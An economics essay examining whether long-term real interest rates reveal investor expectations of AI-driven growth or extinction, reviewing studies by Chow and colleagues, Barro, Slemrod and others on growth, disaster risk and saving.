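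The simple Ramsey rule applies to safe loans, but old government debt was risky. The two dates at which Rogoff and colleagues most consistently find a break in the trend are the Black Death and 1557, when Philip II of Spain stopped paying his lenders. Suppose a king offers 10% on a loan and each year there is a 5% chance that he repays nothing. The lender's expected return is 0.95 × 1.10 − 1 = 4.5%. If a parliament later takes over the debt and always pays, lenders will accept 4.5%, so the recorded yield falls by 5.5 points although the return they require has not changed. Governments became more reliable over roughly the same centuries in which growth sped up. Falling default risk could make faster growth appear to go with lower real rates, even if growth itself was pushing safe rates up.

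Lower default risk can hardly explain the whole decline. A 5% annual risk of losing everything is high for a lender who can choose among borrowers, yet eliminating it would explain only about half of the 11 points. Other changes must explain the rest, perhaps greater patience, longer lives or better ways to trade debt, and they more than offset any amount by which growth raised rates.

Inflation is also hard to measure so far back. Historians reconstruct price levels from scattered records, in which one bad harvest could sharply raise grain prices, and nobody recorded what lenders expected prices to do. This is a serious problem when comparing a particular decade's real rate with its growth, but a smaller one for the seven-century trend, because annual errors partly cancel out. The downward trend also does not appear when the last 150 years are taken alone, so the case for it depends on the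 older records, in which inflation and default risk are most uncertain.

### Expected inflation and expected growth

Even for the twentieth century, economists disagree about how to estimate expected inflation. American inflation rose from 1% in 1914 to 20% in 1917. Suppose a ten-year bond yields 4% in a year when inflation is 20%, and inflation is then 1% in each of the next nine years. Subtracting the current year's inflation from the yield, as Hansen and Seshadri do with their long-term rates, gives a real yield of −16%. But inflation over the life of the bond averages 2.9%, so someone who had foreseen it would have expected a real return of about 1%.

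Forecasting equations reduce this error but don't remove it, because they assume that people extrapolate from recent prices in a fixed way. Lunsford and West's equation gives a sharp rise in expected inflation in 1946, and so a sharp fall in the real rate. But a lender who remembered how far prices dropped after the First World War might have expected them to fall again. Surveys of forecasters and inflation-linked bonds don't require this assumption, but they cover only recent decades.

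A bigger flaw is that almost all of these results use actual growth, while the Ramsey rule relates the real rate to expected growth. Borio and colleagues use actual growth in their main tests to avoid the difficulty of measuring expectations.

An invented example shows how badly that can go wrong. In a certain country, impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is normally 2%, so the ten-year real yield is 3%. An unforeseen technology raises growth to 6% in the 1950s. The yield at the start of 1950 is still 3%, because investors expect 2% growth. By 1960, after a decade of 6% growth, they expect it to continue, so the yield is 7%. But the technology stops raising growth, which returns to 2% in the 1960s.

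| Start of | Growth investors expect | Ten-year real yield | Growth over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 1950 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 1960 | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| 1970 | 2% | 3% | 2% |

In this country the correlation between the yield and expected growth is 1. The correlation between the yield and the growth that followed is −0.33, which is more negative than the average that Hansen and Seshadri found for the United States. One unexpected boom is enough to reverse the sign when the record covers only four decades, and the actual American record since 1890 covers only twelve.

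Surprises in growth also make its effect on yields look too small. Suppose investors' forecasts are right on average, expected growth varies by half a point, and surprises vary by 1.5 points. With θ at 1, an economist who compared yields with actual growth would find that yields rose by only 0.1 points for each extra point of growth, instead of a full point, because most of the variation in growth was unexpected and had no effect on yields. On these assumptions, the 0.09 that Borio and colleagues found for the period since 1980 is roughly what the Ramsey rule predicts.

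Their figure of −0.09 for the full period fits less easily. They reply to this kind of objection that random errors can shrink an estimate towards zero, but would not flip it from significantly positive to significantly negative between periods. That is correct for random errors, but the argument is weaker if the errors are largest when growth is unusual, as they may be after a war or in a depression, when inflation is also hardest to predict.

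They once tried to account for expectations directly, by assuming that investors correctly forecast average growth and inflation over the next ten years, apart from unpredictable errors. On that assumption, an extra percentage point of expected growth lowered bond yields by 1.6 points over the full period and by 3.7 points between 1950 and 1979. The 3.7-point fall is very hard to believe. The estimates for 1950 to 1979 also imply that higher expected inflation reduced nominal yields, when it should have raised them about one for one. The full-period growth estimate is harder to dismiss, because the estimated effect of inflation over that period is almost exactly one for one. Still, estimates that vary this much probably mean that investors did not forecast the next decade nearly as well as the method requires.

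If so, the Ramsey rule may be right, and the historical correlation may be weak because investors failed to anticipate growth. Low bond yields would still be evidence that investors do not expect a boom from AGI, but much weaker evidence that no boom is coming, since investors would have a record of failing to foresee booms.

But unforeseen growth cannot explain the whole record. American growth slowed from 4.4% a year in the business cycle that ended in 1969 to 3.3% in the one that ended in 1990, and investors in the 1980s had plenty of time to notice. With θ at 1, the slowdown should have lowered the real rate by about one point. Instead, Hamilton and colleagues' figures show that the average real short-term rate was three points higher, so other influences must have raised it by about four points. The fight against inflation was probably one of them, but long-term real yields also peaked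 in the 1980s. Trend growth in rich countries has seldom changed by more than a point or two from one generation to the next, and changes of that size have not been the main driver of real rates.

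## Tests that use growth forecasts and inflation-linked bonds

Most historical studies had to guess what inflation lenders expected, and used actual growth in place of expected growth. Chow and colleagues avoided both weaknesses in their reply by using yields on inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. The figures below come from the November 2023 draft. In the 2026 version, real rates are still positively correlated across countries with both expected growth and the growth that followed, according to a summary by Andrews and Farboodi.

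### Measuring the real rate

Chow and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work is that it extrapolated inflation from recent prices. In September 2023, simple extrapolation would have predicted American inflation of about 3.7% over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

For 14 countries, they measure the ten-year real rate using the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a larger group, they take the yield on ordinary ten-year government bonds and subtract the inflation that forecasters expect over the same ten years. The inflation and growth forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that polls economists at banks and consultancies. Its *Long Term Economic Forecasts in Excel* covers 89 countries, with some records starting in 1989. The forecasters give a figure for each year up to five years ahead and an average for years six to ten.

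Inflation-linked yields still include premiums for risk and thin trading. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_, point out that these premiums vary over time, which makes it much harder to infer r* from real yields. The 10-year TIPS yield was unusually high in November 2008, even though the growth outlook was worsening, largely because investors were selling anything less liquid than ordinary Treasuries. Chow and colleagues accept this noise because they think it is probably smaller than the errors in guessing inflation. That seems reasonable for comparisons over many years, but less so for changes over a few months.

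They also try to remove default risk. For 62 countries, the draft uses the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default. It converts this price into a probability of default:

P(default) = 1 − exp(−S × T / (1 − R))

S is the yearly price of insurance as a fraction of the loan, T is the length of the loan in years, and R is the fraction lenders recover after a default, which the authors set at 60%. If insurance costs 1% a year for ten years, the probability of default is about 22%. The authors spread this over the ten years and subtract the result, about 2.2 percentage points, from the bond's yield.

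This adjustment seems too large. A lender who recovers 60% loses only 40% of the loan, so a 22% chance of default means an expected loss of about 9% over the decade, or 0.9 points a year. The authors report that subtracting the insurance price itself gives significant results in the same direction. But they consider some adjustment for default essential, so their findings depend on a correction that nobody can make very precisely in emerging markets.

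### Slopes and R²

They then fit a straight line:

real rate = a + b × expected growth + error

The slope, b, is how many percentage points higher the real rate is, on average, when expected growth is one point higher. If the Ramsey rule holds and nothing else that affects rates moves with expected growth, b is an estimate of θ. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in real rates that the line accounts for. With a single explanatory variable, such as growth, R² is the square of that variable's correlation with real rates.

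As with a low correlation, a low R² is compatible with a steep slope, and the yield argument depends mainly on the slope.

The draft compares real rates with growth forecasts, both in levels and in changes over three lengths of time. Its 16 slopes are below.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | R² |
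|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.01–0.27 |
| Change since last survey | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Two-year change | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Five-year change | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.03–0.10 |

Every slope is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. The 12 slopes for changes average 0.53, so if forecasters raised their growth forecasts from 2% to 3%, the real rate would typically rise by about half a percentage point. However, growth forecasts explain very little of the variation in rates, at most 10% in any of the comparisons of changes.

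Chow and colleagues rightly trust the changes more than the levels. The comparison of levels fits one line to all countries, so it mixes the effect of growth with every other difference between countries such as Brazil and Germany. Comparing changes removes permanent differences between countries. It also removes any steady trend they share, because the constant a absorbs the average change. The comparison therefore tests whether rates rose more than usual when forecasts did.

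The results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Five-year changes measured a few months apart cover mostly the same years, and a global crisis moves forecasts and yields in dozens of countries at once. The draft's standard errors allow for this overlap in time, but the method it names does not normally allow for countries moving together. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish 2025), by two of the same three authors, analyzes the same survey with a method that allows for both.

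### How errors in measurement change the slope

Forecasters' published views are only an approximation to what bond investors expect. The errors add variation that has no effect on yields, so they make the slope too small, just as surprises in actual growth do. If the errors are random, the slope becomes

b = θ × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of investors' true expectations and N is the variance of the errors. When the two are equal, a true θ of 1 produces a slope of 0.5, close to the draft's average.

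Random errors in the real rate, by contrast, lower R² but don't make the slope smaller on average. The slope in levels is only 0.19 for ordinary bonds, and the draft attributes some of the difference to noisy inflation forecasts and default adjustments in emerging markets. But this noise would shrink the slope only if it was related to expected growth. It may well have been, because poorer countries often have both fast expected growth and high default risk. Subtracting too much for default would make their real rates look too low where growth forecasts are high.

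The same mistake could make the slopes for changes too steep. When a country gets into trouble, growth forecasts fall and default insurance becomes more expensive. If the correction for default is too large, the measured safe rate falls even when the true rate has not, and growth appears to affect rates more than it does. The authors limit this problem by dropping cases where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, or the real rate by more than three points. When they put these cases back, the slopes keep their signs and mostly remain significant.

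Longer gaps between observations should reduce the bias from noisy forecasts, because real changes in the outlook build up over five years while one-off errors do not. With ordinary bonds, the slopes rise from 0.23 to 0.82 for consumption and from 0.42 to 0.89 for GDP. With inflation-linked bonds, the consumption slope rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.63, and the GDP slope falls from 0.99 to 0.40. Noise in the growth forecasts probably explains some of these results, but it can't explain all of them.

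### What other forecasts show

Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, found a much steeper slope in a separate test of 12 rich countries between 1990 and 2023, also using Consensus Economics forecasts. They calculated the real rate from forecasts too, by subtracting expected inflation from the ten-year interest rate that forecasters expected five years ahead. An extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 1.8 points higher in the United States and 2.1 points higher across the 12 countries. R² was about 0.6, although their equations also controlled for stock market volatility and, in the 12-country comparison, for permanent differences between countries.

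Their slopes are smaller when they use three-year changes, which they attribute to measurement error. Shared trends could produce the same pattern. Expected growth and real rates both drifted down over these three decades, so comparing levels overstates the effect of growth if anything else was also pushing rates down.

The steep slope may also partly reflect what forecasters learned at university. The same people forecast both growth and rates, and if they believe that slower growth means lower rates, they will cut both forecasts together even if bond markets don't work that way. Gormsen and Lazarus acknowledge the problem but reply that many of these forecasters work at institutions that trade bonds, so their beliefs affect prices. They also check their estimates against share prices, which they did not use to make them. Across the G7, the part of the change in real rates that growth and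 volatility leave unexplained is closely correlated with changes in share valuations, with an R² of about 0.8. This result is encouraging, but the sample is only seven countries.

In *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*, Leduc and Rudebusch (2014) found a correlation of 0.5 between the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) long-run forecasts of growth and of the real short-term rate since the mid-1990s. The CBO explained that it had lowered its interest rate forecasts partly because it expected slower growth, so the correlation is evidence more about the CBO's model than about markets. Among the business economists in the Blue Chip survey, the correlation since 1986 was zero. After 2012 they lowered their growth forecasts while their forecasts of the real short-term rate rose slightly.

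Leduc and Rudebusch leave open whether the Blue Chip economists ignored growth or balanced it against other influences. American forecasts give a slope of 1.8 or no relationship, depending on the survey, the years and the interest rate used. The evidence for a positive link is stronger in the international data, where growth forecasts have varied more.

Long-range forecasts are also prone to overreaction. Halperin and Mazlish found that forecasters who are unusually optimistic about the distant future tend to be too optimistic, and that forecasters tend to revise their forecasts too far. This overreaction is more than twice as large for years six to ten as for year five. If bond investors change their expectations by only half as much as forecasters do, a measured slope of 0.53 means that the real rate moves by about 1.06 points for each point of growth that investors expect. If investors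 overreact as much as forecasters do, no correction is needed. The survey covers only forecasters, so it cannot show which of these is true.

### Real yields and the growth that followed

In the draft, Chow and colleagues repeat the original post's comparison of inflation-linked yields with later growth in four countries, using yields from the last trading day of each year up to 2022. As in the post, higher yields tended to be followed by faster growth. They take this as a sign that growth expectations were rational, meaning that investors who demanded higher real yields were right to expect faster growth.

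The overlap between periods is worst at the longest horizon. For the United States, where the series begins in 1999, only the yields from 1999 to 2002 can be compared with a full 20 years of growth by 2022. Those four comparisons cover almost the same two decades, so they are close to a single observation. Britain's longer record, which starts in the mid-1980s, is still too short to contain two separate 20-year periods.

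Shared trends are a more serious problem here than in the comparisons of changes. Over these decades, populations aged and grew more slowly. Fewer new workers meant slower GDP growth, and people saving for longer retirements pushed down real rates, so the two would have fallen together even if investors had never thought about growth. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, attribute part of the worldwide fall in real rates to weaker growth prospects, but more of it to changes in the desire to save and invest. They count ageing and inequality among the causes of higher saving.

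The draft's fitted line isn't much use for forecasting growth. The authors note that a 10-year real yield of 1.6% in the United States at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, while Britain's yield of −0.2% would predict 0.7%. They rightly say that this takes the results far too seriously. The American yield of 2.91% on 2 December 2026 would predict growth of about 4% a year until 2036. That is 1.4 points higher than the forecast from four years earlier, mostly because yields rose for reasons unrelated to growth.

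### The unfinished test with patents

None of these comparisons shows that expected growth causes higher rates. In a recession, forecasters often cut even their ten-year growth forecasts while central banks cut interest rates. This produces a positive slope even if households give no thought to their future consumption.

Chow and colleagues planned to get around this by using Leonid Kogan and colleagues' measure of patent value, which is based on how a company's share price moved when it received a patent. A surprisingly valuable patent is good news about future technology, and a central bank's decision is unlikely to have caused it. If real yields rose after such news, that would be good evidence that expected growth pushes them up. However, few patents are important enough to change expectations for a whole economy.

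The draft's introduction describes this test, but the section meant to contain it reads "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, reposted in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher real rates, and doesn't mention patents. Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 version's finding as a correlation. The causal claim therefore still depends on theory and on positive slopes in comparisons that don't rule out other explanations.

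### The productivity boom of the 1990s

The late 1990s are the closest thing in the bond data to a direct test of how real yields respond when a new technology raises growth. Investors could see growth rising at the time, and from 1997 they could buy TIPS. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, estimates that US output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, compared with 1.7% before. By the end, output per hour was 14% higher than it would have been on the old trend.

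Real rates rose during the boom, as the Ramsey rule predicts. The first 10-year TIPS, sold in January 1997, yielded a little over 3.4%, and a new one sold in January 2000 yielded about 4.3%. Klein notes that rates were higher at the start of the boom than they are today, and dipped during the emerging-market debt crises of 1997 and 1998.

We cannot calculate the slope from the 0.9-point rise alone, because we do not know exactly how much growth investors expected in 2000. The slope was about 0.5 if they expected the whole 1.9-point acceleration to last ten years, and about 0.9 if they expected only half of it to last. Professional forecasters raised their long-run growth forecasts in these years, but by much less than productivity had accelerated.

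Factors other than growth also affected yields. The Federal Reserve was raising rates in 1999, and TIPS were new and thinly traded, so buyers may have demanded extra yield. The federal budget had moved into surplus, which tends to lower yields because the government borrows less. Foreigners were also buying large amounts of American assets, and Gormsen and Lazarus think this demand may explain why American real rates fell more in these years than growth and uncertainty would suggest.

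The later fall in yields fits poorly with a simple reading of the boom. Klein dates the boom's end to about 2004, but the 10-year real yield was already below 2.9% throughout 2003, having fallen by at least 1.4 points while productivity was still growing quickly. By then the stock market had crashed, the economy had been through the 2001 recession, and the Federal Reserve had cut rates sharply. Perhaps investors had also lost faith in the new economy. Whatever the cause, an observer in 2003 who inferred growth from yields would have missed the productivity boom that was under way.

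The situation in 2026 is different again, because real yields have risen without much of a boom to explain them. According to Klein, American output per hour grew by about 2% over the year to the second quarter, only slightly above its pre-pandemic trend. If growth has contributed to higher yields, it must be mostly growth that investors expect but have not yet seen.

### How large is θ?

The tests support a positive slope, but its size is very uncertain. The draft's estimates run from about 0.2 to 1, and those of Gormsen and Lazarus are around 2. The difference matters even for ordinary growth. American growth expectations fell by about 0.75 percentage points between 1990 and 2023, while the long-run real rate that forecasters expected fell by about 2.5 points. Lower expected growth explains 1.5 points of that fall if the slope is 2, but only 0.4 points if it is 0.53.

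Evidence from individual households can give very different estimates of θ. Best and colleagues (2020) studied British mortgages, whose interest rates jump when the loan exceeds certain fractions of the house's value. Borrowers who are willing to shift spending between years should make a slightly larger down payment to stay below a jump. Few did so as readily as standard models assume, which implies a θ of about 10. If that value applied to the whole economy, a one-point fall in expected growth would lower the real rate by ten points, and no such fall has occurred. Economists who study business cycles often choose values of θ above 1, while those who study asset prices typically choose values below 1.

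For the yield argument, the slope from bond markets is more relevant than one from mortgages because it combines the effects of new goods, habits and foreign capital. But it includes those effects only as they operated in the past, at ordinary rates of growth. The draft's main regressions also exclude cases where the GDP growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, which are the largest shocks to expected growth in the data. A jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would be 56 times as large as the biggest change they include.

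## Expected extinction and rare disasters move real rates in opposite directions

The evidence on growth bears on only half of the yield argument, which also holds that investors would demand high real rates if they expected AI to kill everyone. This second effect is easier to calculate because it does not depend on θ.

Suppose humanity has a probability h of dying out in any given year. Someone who lends a unit today will enjoy the repayment next year only if people are still alive, which has a probability of 1 − h. The condition for saving becomes

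1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ / (1 − h)

For small numbers this is close to r = ρ + θg + h. With impatience (ρ) at 1%, growth (g) at 2% and θ at 1, the real rate is 3.0% with no extinction risk (h) and 4.1% with a 1% annual risk. The increase only compensates lenders for the chance that humanity will be extinct before they are repaid.

If the risk of extinction is the same every year, it adds about the same amount to yields at every maturity. At 1% a year, humanity has a 90.4% chance of surviving ten years, so a bond with a single payment in ten years loses 9.6% of its price, or about 1% a year. A 30-year bond loses 26%, also about 1% a year. A risk confined to one year affects maturities less evenly. A 10% chance of extinction in 2035 alone would not affect a bond maturing in 2034, but it would add about 1.1 percentage points to today's 10-year yield and just over a third of a point to the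 30-year yield.

A risk of 1% a year is high even by the standards of people who worry about AI. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Spread evenly over thirty years, 10% is about 0.35% a year. If bond investors shared that fear, it would add only about a third of a percentage point to real yields, which would be hard to notice.

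New goods and concern for status complicate the link between growth and real rates, but they matter much less when the risk is extinction. Chow and colleagues point out that even if these factors kept marginal utility high during an AI boom, a risk of extinction would still raise the real rate, because people can't benefit from new products unless they survive to use them.

The calculation assumes that total consumption cannot change. But if the economy can switch from making machines to making consumer goods, people who fear extinction can consume more and invest less. The real rate then rises by less than h at first, and approaches h as capital becomes scarcer and each remaining machine earns more. If the rate rose by the full h at once, it would compensate lenders completely and they would have no reason to save less. So when fear of extinction visibly reduces saving, the real rate has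 probably risen by less than h.

### Disasters that people survive

The risk of an economic collapse that leaves people alive but poorer lowers real rates, because a bond that still pays after the collapse acts as insurance. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that consumption falls to half of what it would otherwise have been. With θ at 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth twice as much after the collapse, so next year's payment is worth on average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 times as much as it would be without the risk. People are therefore willing to lend at 2.0% instead of 3.0%. With θ at 2, the payment is worth four times as much after the collapse, and the real rate falls from 5.1% to 2.0%.

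Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that fear of such collapses could explain why safe assets pay so little compared with shares. Many economists thought his explanation required implausibly frequent or severe disasters. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) found 60 cases in 35 countries in which GDP per person fell by at least 15%, with an average fall of 29%. This amounts to a 1.7% chance of disaster per country per year. In Barro's model, with θ at 4, adding this risk lowers the expected real return on short-term government bills from 12.7% to 3.5%. Each further percentage point of annual risk would lower it by about 5.3 points.

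The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In the standard model, a higher chance of disaster lowers the safe rate so much that even the prices of risky assets tend to rise. In *Variable Rare Disasters*, Gabaix considers this an anomaly and recommends a model that separates people's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. The safe rate still falls in that model, but by less.

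Barro's historical evidence on interest rates comes mostly from American wars. He estimates that the expected real return on short-term lending was −6.6% in 1864, −5.7% in 1918 and −6.8% in 1942, and suggests that each war made people more afraid of future disasters. The pattern fits the theory, but wartime governments also controlled prices and borrowing costs, and patriotic households may have lent for less than they would have in peacetime, so there is little basis for attributing much of a −6.8% real rate to fear alone.

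Safe assets also have to hold their value in the disaster. Government bills earned an average real return of 7.5% a year in the countries for which Barro has data from the Great Depression, but lost 18% a year in the Second World War. Barro estimates that governments partly defaulted in 25 of the 60 disasters, usually by letting inflation erode their debts. TIPS would protect investors from inflation, but not from a government that refuses to pay or no longer exists.

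### When AI could bring either

An AI catastrophe could be either an extinction or a disaster that people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) counts both extinction and survival in a permanently and drastically worse state as existential risks. According to Chow and colleagues, the median respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because the question combined the two outcomes, we cannot tell from the answer whether a bond investor with the same views should demand a higher yield or accept a lower one.

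The table shows the yield, in percent, that investors would require on a one-year bond, with impatience at 1% and growth at 2% if nothing goes wrong.

| Annual risk | Yield, θ = 1 | Yield, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 1% chance of extinction | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 1% chance that consumption halves, bonds pay in full | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% chance that consumption halves, bonds pay half | 3.0 | 4.0 |
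| 1% chance that consumption halves, bonds pay nothing | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.5% chance of extinction, 0.5% chance that consumption halves, bonds pay in full | 3.0 | 4.0 |

In the last row, investors see a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, but with θ at 1 the yield is the same as if they saw none, because the effects of extinction risk and disaster risk cancel. With θ at 2, the yield falls by one percentage point, and extinction would have to make up three-quarters of the total risk to keep the yield unchanged.

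What happens to property matters just as much. If AI left most people alive but destroyed or seized their savings, bonds would be as useless to them as after extinction, and investors would demand the same 4.1%. But if governments still honored their debts, people who feared losing their livelihoods would want more bonds, and perhaps shares in AI companies as insurance, so bond yields would fall.

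The claim that yields rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly therefore doesn't hold for disasters that people survive. Investors could become much more afraid of AI while real yields stayed the same or fell.

### Why bond prices cannot separate doom from abundance

Extinction and extreme abundance affect bonds in the same way. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call them "doom" and "bliss". Their model includes an uncertain date after which extra consumption adds nothing to anyone's welfare, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has all they could want. A bond's price depends on how likely that date is to arrive before the bond matures.

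In the example with θ at 1, a 1% annual chance of bliss therefore raises the real rate from 3.0% to 4.1%, as a 1% chance of doom does. If investors who expected a 1% annual chance of bliss from AI learned that it would kill everyone instead, bond yields would not change as long as the probability stayed at 1%.

Expected explosive growth and expected extinction affect bond values identically only if growth leaves people wanting nothing more. With θ at 1, an extra unit of consumption after ten years of 30% growth would still be worth about 7% of what it is worth today, so bonds would be slightly more valuable than if people expected extinction instead. That difference is too small to detect without already knowing the probabilities.

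Share prices are of limited help in telling these risks apart. Extinction would make shares and bonds equally worthless, as Chow and colleagues note, whereas an ordinary disaster usually hurts shares more than bonds. Comparing the prices of risky and safe assets could in principle separate changes in expected growth from changes in the chance of an extreme outcome, but in Andrews and Farboodi's model no asset price can distinguish doom from bliss.

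### Do people who expect to die sooner save less?

The extinction effect relies on people caring less about future money when they are less likely to be alive to spend it. Chow and colleagues review several studies that test this on individuals, two of them in Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used differences in when and where a new AIDS treatment became available. Where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. The treatment may also have raised expected incomes by keeping people healthy enough to work, so longer life expectancy may not explain all of the extra saving.

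Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem, which makes theirs the best evidence in the group. They changed people's beliefs about how long they would live without changing their health. Many Malawians were too pessimistic about their life expectancy and invested more in farming and livestock after the researchers gave them more accurate information.

Huntington's disease is an inherited condition that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But education is an unusual investment because people cannot leave it to anyone, so someone who gives up on a degree might still buy bonds for their children. The disease also disables people before it kills them, which leaves them fewer working years in which to use a degree.

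In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who are pessimistic about their own survival save less, after accounting for their attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic circumstances. Other differences between optimists and pessimists could explain this survey result, but it is consistent with the Malawian experiment.

### Nuclear fear and saving

The Cold War comes closer to a threat of shared extinction. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, compared American private saving from 1948 to 1979 with the "doomsday clock", on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows the danger of nuclear war as minutes to midnight. Allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, the saving rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower when the clock stood at two minutes, the closest to midnight in those years, than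 when it stood at twelve, the furthest. The saving rate averaged 10.2% over the period.

The clock changed only eight times in the sample, so anything else that changed between those periods could explain the result. It also records the opinion of the *Bulletin*'s board, not the public's. Barro considered using the clock but rejected it because he thought its settings reflected an ideology that treats toughness as dangerous and disarmament as safe.

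Slemrod (1988), *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used Gallup polls from 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. In countries where the share of people who thought a world war was at least 50% likely within ten years was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 points lower, after controlling for age structure, income growth and pensions. When Slemrod gave every country equal weight, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

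The 4.1-point figure is implausibly large. The average saving rate in these countries was about 15%, so if an extra tenth of the population had stopped saving, the national rate would have fallen by only 1.5 points. To explain the rest, those people would have had to run up large debts, or everyone else would have had to become more fearful too. Much of the correlation probably comes from some other difference between high-saving countries, such as Japan, and low-saving countries, such as the United States.

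Comparisons of individuals avoid some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used 1990 telephone surveys of Americans. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The pattern remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. An earlier study by Russett and Lackey, which Slemrod summarizes, found no consistent relationship in national data for several advanced countries, but found that more fearful individuals saved less.

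The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues reverses some of these results. It reports that more fear went with more saving in both Slemrod's 1982 paper and the 1990 surveys, which would count against the extinction channel, but the original papers report that more fear went with less saving. The clock may have caused part of the confusion. Its reading falls as danger rises, so a positive correlation between minutes to midnight and saving means that people saved less when the danger was greater.

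### From one person's death to everyone's

Chow and colleagues accept that the individual studies support only the first step of the argument, because one person who stops saving does not change the interest rate. But if everyone expected extinction, the rate would have to rise or investment would have to fall.

Extinction risk should also reduce parents' incentive to save by more than a risk to their own lives alone does. A parent with a fatal illness may save more to provide for the children, but in Slemrod's model a nuclear war also kills a person's heirs, which removes that reason to save. The response to individual mortality may therefore understate the response to extinction.

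Investment complicates the nuclear comparison. Slemrod argued that a greater threat of war would also make firms less willing to invest, since war could destroy their factories. If firms want to borrow less while households want to lend less, the interest rate could move in either direction. The effect on firms' borrowing matters most when their owners survive the war and still have to repay their loans. In an extinction, both borrower and lender die, so the risk does not make borrowing less attractive.

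Interest rates during the Cold War give the extinction channel little support. Slemrod estimated from opinion polls that between a quarter and a half of Americans in the 1950s and 1960s thought a nuclear war was likely within five years. In 1963, 89% put their chances of surviving one at 50-50 or worse. Someone who saw a 50% chance of war within five years, and a 50% chance of surviving it, would have put their annual risk of being killed at 5.6%. If people with those beliefs had set interest rates, and had considered only the risk of dying in a war, real rates should have been nearly six points higher than normal. But by Barro's estimates, the expected real return on Treasury bills was between 2.2% and 3.7% from 1964 to 1969.

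Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott used the same period to criticize Rietz's theory of disasters. They argued that nuclear war must have seemed more likely before the Cuban missile crisis than after it, yet real rates did not rise afterwards as the theory predicts. Barro replied that a greater chance of nuclear war lowers the real rate by raising the risk of disaster, but also raises the rate by making the government less likely to repay its debts, especially if the war would end the world, so the theory makes no clear prediction.

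This reply is reasonable, but it also means that Cold War evidence cannot confirm the extinction channel. Investors may not have shared the public's fears. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), which Chow and colleagues cite, concluded from daily share prices that investors saw very little risk that nuclear weapons would be used during the Cuban missile crisis. People may also tell a pollster that war is likely without planning their finances around it, and the same could be true of people who say they fear AI.

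### Planning for the outcomes in which people survive

Some critics doubt that expecting extinction should lead anyone to spend their savings. What a person did with their money won't matter if humanity dies out, but someone who has spent everything will be poor if it survives. On this view, sensible people plan as if they will survive, just as a card player who can win only with one particular card plays as if it will come.

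This reasoning is flawed because money spent before an extinction still benefits people. A person who spends $100 on dinner today enjoys it whatever happens, but $100 saved for next year is useful only if humanity survives. Being poor later does harm a person, but that harm has to be weighted by the chance of being alive to suffer it. Spending money to prevent the extinction also uses it now, so it pushes interest rates up just as buying dinner does.

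The critics have a good point that this effect may be small. Suppose someone has $1 million to spend over twenty years, is not impatient, earns no interest and has a θ of 1. With no risk of extinction, they would spend $50,000 a year. If there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out after ten years, their best plan is to spend about $52,600 a year in the first decade and $47,400 a year in the second. Switching from even spending to this plan is worth only as much to them as an extra $70 a year, so many people would not bother.

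If the chance of extinction is 50%, the best plan is to spend about $66,700 a year at first and $33,300 a year later, which is worth about $2,900 a year. People have much more reason to act on a large, near-term risk than on a small one. A 10% risk could therefore affect real rates by even less than the formula implies, because most people who believe in it would gain so little by saving less.

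## What probability of transformative AI current yields imply

In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues respond to the weak historical record by arguing that growth on the scale of transformative AI would "drown out" every other influence on real rates. The arithmetic would support them if investors were certain of a boom. If everyone knew that growth was about to rise from 2% to 30%, the draft's slopes of about 0.2 to 1 imply that the extra 28 points of growth would add between 5.6 and 28 points to the real rate. Yields on 10- and 30-year TIPS have stayed between about −1% and a little over 4%, so even the smallest of these increases would be unmistakable. A four-point swing could hide the boom only if the slope were below about 0.14.

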